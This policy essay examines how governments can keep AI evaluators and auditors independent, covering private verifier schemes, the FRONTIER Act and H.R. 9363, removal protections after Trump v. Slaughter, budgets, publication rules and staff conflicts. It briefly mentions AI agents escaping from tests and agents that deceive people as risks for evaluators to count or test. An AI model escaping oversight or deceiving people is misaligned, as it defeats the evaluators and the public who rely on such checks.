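The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the best-known alternative to a single government regulator in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). The government would set target outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these firms but could choose which. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any firm that missed the targets.

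This works best for accidents that happen often enough to count. Suppose a good private regulator keeps the risk of a catastrophe at 1% a year, while a lenient one lets it rise to 3%. Over ten years, the good regulator has a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe and the lenient one has a 74% chance, so the government would probably see two clean records. It could count smaller incidents instead, such as agents escaping from tests, but it would depend on developers to report them.

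*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy researcher Dean Ball, proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that chose to join. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This would give developers a reason to join, and to avoid any body that seemed likely to lose its authorisation. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages developers to be careful, so giving up that safeguard in exchange for certification would be a bad trade for the public if certificates were easy to get.

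Congress has considered making such audits compulsory. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, under which CAISI's director would license "independent verification organizations". Large developers would have to hire one to audit them twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July the two introduced a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), that keeps much of the plan and would have a new under secretary of commerce for AI security run it. The bill was still before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

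The bill goes well beyond the accord. Its verification rules cover developers with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years. The verifier would have a right to unredacted records and access to staff, and would have to report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not get the final version changed before officials saw it. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy. The under secretary could also order another assessment to check the first, so repeat checks like Gujarat's would be possible but not guaranteed.

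Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. A clause forbids developers from tying an auditor's pay to its findings, but it applies to a separate yearly audit of whether a company follows its own safety policy. The bill leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to later regulations. It also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they commit wilful misconduct. Few firms would take the job if one disaster could bankrupt them, but the protection also lowers L, what a verifier loses if it is caught.

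The main remaining threat is the loss of a licence. The under secretary would have to revoke it if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate protection. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer ignored. This rewards thorough work, but it also rewards verifiers for listing every weakness they can think of. Officials might then struggle to pick out the serious ones.

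| Plan | Must developers take part? | Who chooses the auditor? | Main threat to a lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Developer | Damage to its reputation |
| Regulatory markets | Yes | Developer, from a licensed list | Loss of licence |
| Ball's scheme | No, but members gain legal protection | Developer, from an authorised list | Loss of authorisation |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if very large | Developer, from a licensed list | Loss of licence |
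| Gujarat since 2015 | Yes | Lottery | Repeat checks |

### Are many auditors harder to capture than one agency?

Supporters of these plans argue that a company can capture a single agency but not a whole market. The advocacy group Fathom praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers, letting them improve their methods, and letting the government remove those whose work failed. Private firms can also pay salaries that AISI and CAISI can't, because developers can afford large fees.

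The argument leaves out that a developer who can choose among ten auditors needs only one of them to pass its model. Suppose that each auditor has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model by mistake, and that these mistakes are independent.

| How the audit works | Chance that a dangerous model passes |
|---|---|
| A lottery picks one auditor | 20% |
| The developer privately consults two and uses the more lenient | 36% |
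| The developer privately consults five and uses the most lenient | 67% |
| Two auditors must both approve the model | 4% |

The developer in this example gets the result it wants by keeping the other opinions private, as banks could with preliminary ratings, even though no auditor is corrupt or has become less careful. If the auditors' errors were correlated, all four figures would move towards 20%. Shopping around would then help developers less, but a second auditor would also protect the public less.

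Competition between auditors helps when the developer can't choose between their results. A government could assign auditors by lottery, or let developers choose but make them disclose every auditor they had consulted. Neither the accord nor the FRONTIER Act requires a lottery. A lottery would have to exclude auditors that did other business with the developer, and with only a handful of very large developers and few qualified auditors, there might not be many left to choose from.

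Private auditors also have few clients, and one that works for two developers could lose half its income by offending either. AISI risks losing access to a model when it criticises a developer, but the Treasury still pays its staff. A private auditor is therefore easier to influence in this respect than the public evaluator it might replace.

Licensing doesn't remove political influence either. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the official who grants and revokes verifiers' licences. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry but gives them no comparable protection from politicians. A verifier might therefore worry about losing its licence if it embarrassed the administration, but feel secure if it pleased a developer with allies in the White House.

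### Dividing the work between public and private auditors

The most direct comparison with other industries is *Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?*, which Merlin Stein, Milan Gandhi and colleagues presented at the 2024 conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They compared auditing in nine industries and concluded that the right mix of public and private auditors depends on how dangerous the product is, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to check a company's claims. AI scores high on all three, so they wanted public bodies to take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings.

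They thought private auditors, under public oversight, could check a company's management and security more efficiently, and could also run black-box tests, which use only a model's answers. The accord's audits are mostly work of these kinds, since they check whether a company's controls work as intended. Private auditors are therefore a reasonable choice, but the accord leaves out the public oversight.

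Stein and colleagues estimated that public bodies in a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for AI auditing, as they do for nuclear safety and the life sciences. AISI's technical team and the AI Office's safety unit are both smaller than that. Private auditors could do some of this work, but a government that wanted repeat checks like Gujarat's would still need its own testers, or money to hire auditors the developers had not chosen.

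## Rules that protect a public evaluator's independence

The department a government puts its testers in affects which results they can comfortably report. For 20 years the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a legal duty both to promote nuclear power and to police its safety. In 1957 it published a study estimating that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. When government scientists updated the study in 1964 and 1965 for the larger reactors then planned, their worst-case estimate rose to about 45,000 deaths. The AEC didn't publish the update, and the public saw it only in 1973.

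### Separating testing from promotion

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection the following January, while a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development. After that, reactor inspectors no longer had to worry that bad findings would set back their own programme.

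The split worked only partly, because the NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found evidence that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. This looks like what Kwak calls cultural capture, and a change in the law could not quickly fix it.

Later critics had the opposite complaint, that the NRC has a reason to be too cautious because it gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement to make clear that regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Excessive caution would do less damage at an AI evaluator that can't block a release.

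Also in 1974, Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, out of the Department of Transportation, whose decisions it often had to criticise. Like AISI and CAISI, and unlike the NRC, the board has no power to regulate. By its own count, regulators and companies adopt about four in five of its recommendations. An evaluator can therefore leave its department and still have influence, though the board has the advantage that plane crashes attract wide public attention.

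CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War. The Energy Department has national security laboratories, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's role of promoting nuclear power. Moving CAISI there could replace one conflict of interest with another.

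None of the three main AI evaluators fully separates evaluating AI from promoting it. AISI's parent, the Cabinet Office, is spreading AI through the civil service, and the EU's AI Office has its own teams that encourage innovation. A separate agency would remove these conflicts, but it would have to build its own links with the security services and compete for ministers' attention.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

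The main bill to give the American center a legal basis is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, argued that it was unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also supported a permanent center but wanted it to focus on technical standards. A law can therefore make an evaluator permanent without settling how much evaluation it does.

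The House Science Committee's text would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. A president could no longer abolish the center by order. Its director would have to evaluate American systems as well as those of foreign adversaries, whereas the assessments the existing center published in 2026 covered only Chinese models.

But the bill would let the director decide whether to publish any evaluation. It would also bar the center from publishing any information a company had provided, unless the company agreed. A developer could argue that this covers everything testers learn from a model it has lent them, which would give it a veto over any damaging report. A narrower reading would apply the veto to the developer's documents but not to the center's own test results. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence to the bill that says which reading is correct.

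The bill also bars any American government, federal or local, from using the information to regulate the company's related activities. This gives developers a reason to be frank, but officials could learn of a danger and be unable to use the evidence.

The center would have stronger protection against being ignored. Its director would have a seat in any interagency White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Such access might have helped in June 2026, when the center had little influence over the government's largest AI decisions.

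The bill authorises $20m a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120m in all, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The center would expire five years after the bill became law, so its staff would depend on Congress to renew it. The expiry date gives Congress a chance to correct mistakes, but it also gives anyone the center has offended a chance to get it shut down by blocking renewal.

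The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on a larger budget before the bill went further. The bill tracker Modern Action lists no action since the vote. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

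They would then face a different Congress. The November elections left Democrats with at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, who could chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has co-sponsored a Republican bill to make the center permanent. In October she went further and called for continuous testing by government and outside groups against federal standards (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Her plan has no legislative text yet.

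### Appointing and dismissing the director

A law can protect an evaluator without protecting its director. Under H.R. 9363, the commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would need relevant experience but would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The lack of job protection is a large omission, because the center lost two directors within about three months in 2026. The broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would also leave the appointment to the commerce secretary, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

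Central banks offer the best evidence on job security. In 1992 the economists Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared 72 countries. Among industrial countries, those whose laws gave the central bank more independence had lower inflation. In developing countries the law made no clear difference, but those that frequently replaced their central bank governors tended to have higher inflation. This suggests that legal protection does little where politicians ignore it, though the study doesn't prove that dismissals caused inflation, because high inflation may also have led to some dismissals.

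A fixed term is a weak safeguard if the director can still be dismissed at will. The FBI director has a ten-year term, but President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. The term still has some value, because the public can see that the director left early and ask why.

American law now limits how strongly officials can be protected from dismissal. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The court ruled by six votes to three that officials who exercise the president's executive power must be removable at will. It overruled a 1935 decision that had protected such commissions.

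Congress may still be able to protect the head of an AI evaluator from being fired. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court did not rule on "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. The Court had twice before allowed Congress to limit the removal of some of these officers. A center director appointed by the commerce secretary might count as an inferior officer, but *Slaughter* makes those two earlier decisions less secure.

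The court also distinguished executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress make laws. An evaluator that only tests and reports seems to have powers of the second kind. But a judge could easily see CAISI as part of the executive, because it is inside an executive department and helps the president's staff make decisions.

The argument would be stronger if the evaluator worked for Congress. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. But such a body cannot enforce the law. In *Slaughter*, the court held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. An evaluator that could force developers to hand over models would probably be exercising executive power, so in the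 United States its director may not be protected from dismissal.

Britain has no such constitutional obstacle. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which publishes the official forecasts for the economy and public finances, has had a statutory basis since 2011. The chancellor needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair. Parliament could give AISI's director the same protection. The main drawback is that a poor director, or one too close to a developer, would also be harder to remove.

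No AI evaluator has an arrangement like the OBR's. Permanent EU officials are hard to dismiss, but the European Commission can move the head of the AI Office to another post.

### Budgets and industry fees

Politicians who can't dismiss a director can still cut the budget. CAISI's funding depends on an annual vote, so Congress can punish the agency within a year of a report that lawmakers dislike. AISI's 2025 award of £240m covers several years, which gives it time to publish awkward findings before the next negotiation. But multi-year funding weakens Parliament's check on waste, and a government can still reopen it in an emergency.

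Industry fees reduce this dependence on politicians. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid the FDA to review their applications, and an application with clinical data now costs more than $4m. The FDA collects the same fee whether it approves or rejects the drug. The money let the FDA hire more reviewers. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the US Government Accountability Office.

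The conditions attached to the fees caused more concern than the payments. Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry beforehand, including finishing a set share of its reviews by a deadline. An agency that misses too many deadlines can expect a harder negotiation next time.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They estimated that the odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. The estimate was imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8. The odds of later receiving the most serious kind of warning were 4.4 times as high.

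FDA staff disputed some of the data. The researchers corrected errors but stood by their main conclusion, and a larger 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines. Difficult applications might both take longer and involve riskier drugs, which could explain part of the difference. The evidence is still strong enough that an AI evaluator should be wary of promising developers a verdict by a set date. The White House's request for models 30 days before release already creates something close to a deadline.

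A levy could raise money without such a promise. If five developers shared AISI's earlier budget of £66m equally, each would pay £13.2m a year. If one left Britain and the others' bills stayed the same, AISI would lose a fifth of its income, so it would have a new reason to keep every developer happy. Parliament could avoid this by fixing the total and dividing it among the remaining companies, so that four would pay £16.5m each. The NRC is funded in a similar way. Congress sets its budget, and the industry's fees repay nearly all of it.

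A levy can't protect an evaluator from a hostile director. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, without an annual vote in Congress, but in February 2025 its acting director, a Trump appointee, declined to ask for the next instalment.

No major AI evaluator relies on industry fees for its funding. Fees would suit an evaluator that every developer was legally required to deal with. Where testing is voluntary, a fee would give companies another reason to decline it.

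### Fixed publication dates

Politicians can also hold back an evaluator's report without touching its director or budget. A fixed release date makes this harder, because people notice when a report is missing. In September 2022 the British chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The missing forecast added to investors' alarm, and the pound and British government bonds fell sharply. Parliament has since let the OBR publish an assessment on its own initiative if a government announces major measures without one.

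A release date set in advance protects the publication of a result better than it protects the official responsible for it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics announces the release dates for its employment figures long in advance. On 1 August 2025 it published weak figures on schedule, and President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours later. The public still got the figures, but her successors know that they could be dismissed too.

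Another advantage of publication rules for American evaluators is that they probably don't conflict with *Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's right to set general procedures for agencies. Congress could therefore require CAISI to publish a summary of every evaluation, even if the president could dismiss its director at any time.

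A sensible rule might set the publication date at 60 days after testing ends, with extra time if a developer is still repairing a dangerous flaw. Testers wouldn't have to finish by a particular day, which would avoid the problem that Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found at the FDA. An evaluator could still drag out a test to avoid publishing, so it would also need to announce when each test began, or at least tell a parliamentary committee if the model was secret.

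Some details would have to stay secret, and whoever removes them could also remove embarrassing findings. In Britain the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament needs the prime minister's clearance to publish its reports. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference on 17 October 2019. He cleared it on 13 December, the day after a general election. The delay may have had innocent causes, but voters could not read the report before voting.

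A reviewer who works for neither the minister nor the developer would reduce this risk. The United States has an appeals panel for classified documents, with members from several agencies, that has released at least part of most documents people have brought to it. A similar panel for AI could include a judge, a security official and a technical expert. It could ask the developer which details would help an attacker, but decide for itself what to withhold and publish the number of reports it held back.

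Neither AISI nor CAISI has such a duty, though AISI publishes a great deal by choice. A duty would probably lead developers to share less under voluntary agreements, because they could no longer count on an evaluator's discretion. This is one reason to combine the duty with compulsory access.

### Rules for staff and the EU's scientific panel

Cooling-off rules stop officials from moving straight to a company they have overseen. The American rule for senior bank examiners is a useful model. An examiner who has had a lead role in examining a bank for at least two months of their last year in the job may not work for that bank for a year after leaving. The rule makes a job at that bank less valuable to the examiner and leaves other employers open.

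Good evidence suggests that officials care about such restrictions. Some American rules apply only to federal employees who earn more than a certain salary. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found unusually many salaries just below that level. They estimated that, in agencies with broad powers and close dealings with high-paying industries, about a third of the affected officials gave up around 5% of their potential pay to avoid the restrictions. These officials also issued fewer and less costly rules, which fits the theory that regulators are more lenient when they hope for a private job.

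The same finding suggests that a cooling-off rule could make recruitment harder. An engineer who already gives up over $600,000 by spending two years at AISI would lose about $915,000 in total if the rule added a third year away from developers, even on full government pay. The government would also be paying people who had left. If testers stayed two years and then received a year's salary, a third of the salary bill would go to former staff, or a fifth if they stayed four years.

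A narrow rule would restrict staff much less than a broad ban. For example, a tester who had led the evaluation of an OpenAI model might have to wait a year before joining OpenAI but could join Anthropic or METR immediately. Directors should face a broader ban because they decide what to publish about every developer.

All three evaluators have some rules on the jobs staff take after leaving. British civil servants may need permission for a new job for up to two years after they leave, but for most staff their own department decides. Former EU officials have to report new jobs for two years, and the institution can forbid one that conflicts with its interests. American law restricts former officials' contacts with the government more than their choice of employer. It also requires senior officials to report job negotiations within three business days, which helps because the evidence on credit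 analysts suggests that bias is most likely around the time of these negotiations.

US federal employees also may not work on matters that affect their own finances, or those of a company they are negotiating with about a job. An official who has to sell shares to comply can often postpone the capital gains tax, but that doesn't help a recruit who can't find a buyer for shares in a private AI company.

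The EU's scientific panel has stricter rules about current ties to AI providers. The panel advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk. The Commission's rules allow up to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, they must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publicly declare their interests.

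Public declarations let a journalist or rival company spot a conflict that the AI Office has missed. AISI's chair publishes a declaration, but its testers do not. The panel's experts must be independent of all providers, not just the company under review, which guards against an expert who might be harsh towards a rival of a company they have ties to. This requirement could also exclude many professors who advise companies, including companies that build nothing dangerous.

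The panel has less protection from the Commission, which chooses the experts and can decline to reappoint them after two years. The AI Office also doesn't have to act on the panel's alerts. A single longer term would make members less anxious to please the Commission, although fewer experts might accept it.

Higher pay would make these restrictions easier to accept. H.R. 9363 allows up to 15 better-paid experts, who would cost at most $4.5m a year, or 22.5% of the authorised budget. Roll Call reports that Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number.

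### A second examiner

Rules for staff can't help much if the evaluator as a whole is lenient, and outsiders may not notice the leniency until someone else runs the same test. American bank supervision allows this kind of comparison because state and federal officials take turns examining most state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. The schedule doesn't depend on a bank's health, so differences between the examiners' grades can't come from one of them getting weaker banks.

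In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) compared the grades that federal and state examiners gave the same banks. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the main sample covered banks with assets under $10bn from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners lowered a bank's grade almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners raised grades more often, which partly reversed the federal decisions. The gap was largest for management quality, where examiners have to rely most on judgment.

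The leniency seems to have done harm. States with more lenient examiners had higher rates of bank failure, and banks with a larger gap between their state and federal grades were more likely to get into serious trouble later. State examiners were most lenient when local unemployment was high, and they also had less money and expertise than federal examiners. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. For AISI, the closest equivalent to a local official worried about unemployment would be a minister who had promised jobs from a developer's new data centre.

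Two evaluators can catch more flaws if both test every model than if they take turns. Until the 1990s, both sets of examiners visited each bank in every period, and supervision became more lenient when they began alternating. Suppose a strict AI evaluator reports 80% of serious flaws and a lenient one reports 40%. If they take turns, they report 60% on average, less than the strict evaluator would report alone. If both test every model and miss flaws independently, together they report 88%.

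Testing everything twice would take about twice as many experts, who are already scarce. A second evaluator could instead repeat a random fifth of the tests, as checkers did with auditors' work in Gujarat. According to Roll Call, an aide to Cantwell's committee suggested that government testers handle weapons risks while outside groups test whether agents deceive people or escape. This makes good use of each group's skills, but no second evaluator would check either group's results.

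AISI and CAISI have an agreement to share research and testing, and they sometimes test the same models. This is the closest thing to a second examiner at present, but it depends on developers' consent, and CAISI no longer publishes the results outsiders would need to compare its findings with AISI's.

### Conflicts between the remedies

A strict cooling-off rule and a ban on shares both make it harder for developers to influence an evaluator, but together they could leave the evaluator with too few people to find flaws in AI models. Narrow versions of these rules look better for junior testers, whose results colleagues can check, while broad restrictions make more sense for the few leaders who control publication.

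Independence can also reduce an evaluator's influence. According to CNA, a White House official in October cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department to defend a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The concern was reasonable, since an evaluator can't affect a decision it learns about afterwards. But H.R. 9363 shows that a director can attend White House meetings without working for the White House.

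Removing an evaluator's powers can help protect its independence, but it can also make its findings easier to ignore. In November, House Republicans proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board that would investigate major incidents but couldn't regulate anyone, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Its findings would not expose anyone to legal liability, which should make witnesses more willing to talk. The board would need a majority vote to open an investigation, so a few members close to the president or the industry could block one.

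If a government can pass only one reform, a duty to publish is the strongest candidate. It costs little, doesn't shrink the pool of recruits, and makes other kinds of interference easier to see. But it does little for an evaluator that can't get access to models, and AISI would gain less from it than CAISI because AISI already publishes so much.

| Pressure on the evaluator | Remedy | Main cost | Who has it in December 2026 |
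|---|---|---|---|
| Its department wants AI to bring growth | Separate testing from promotion | Less contact with decision-makers | None of the three |
| A new government rewrites its job or closes it | A statute | Compromises with opponents; slower changes | AI Office |
| Politicians dismiss the director over bad news | Fixed term and dismissal only for cause | A poor director is harder to remove; US law limits the protection | None in full |
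| Politicians cut its budget | Funding for several years, or an industry levy | Weaker control of waste; companies may bargain over deadlines | AISI has multi-year funding |
| Ministers or developers hold back a report | Fixed release dates and an independent redactor | Developers may share less voluntarily | None |
| Testers want jobs at developers | Cooling-off periods and disclosure of job talks | Fewer recruits | All three, in different forms |
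| Testers own shares in developers | Sale of the shares, or no work on affected matters | Recruits may lose money; fewer people for each test | CAISSI by law; AISI's chair by agreement |
| Developers pay far more | Higher government pay | Fewer testers for the same budget | AISI, through its technical allowance |
| Experts advise the companies under review | Independence from all providers and public declarations | Excludes some of the best-informed people | The EU's scientific panel |
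| One evaluator is lenient or misses a flaw | A second evaluator tests the same model | Up to twice the cost and staff | AISI and CAISSI, for some models |
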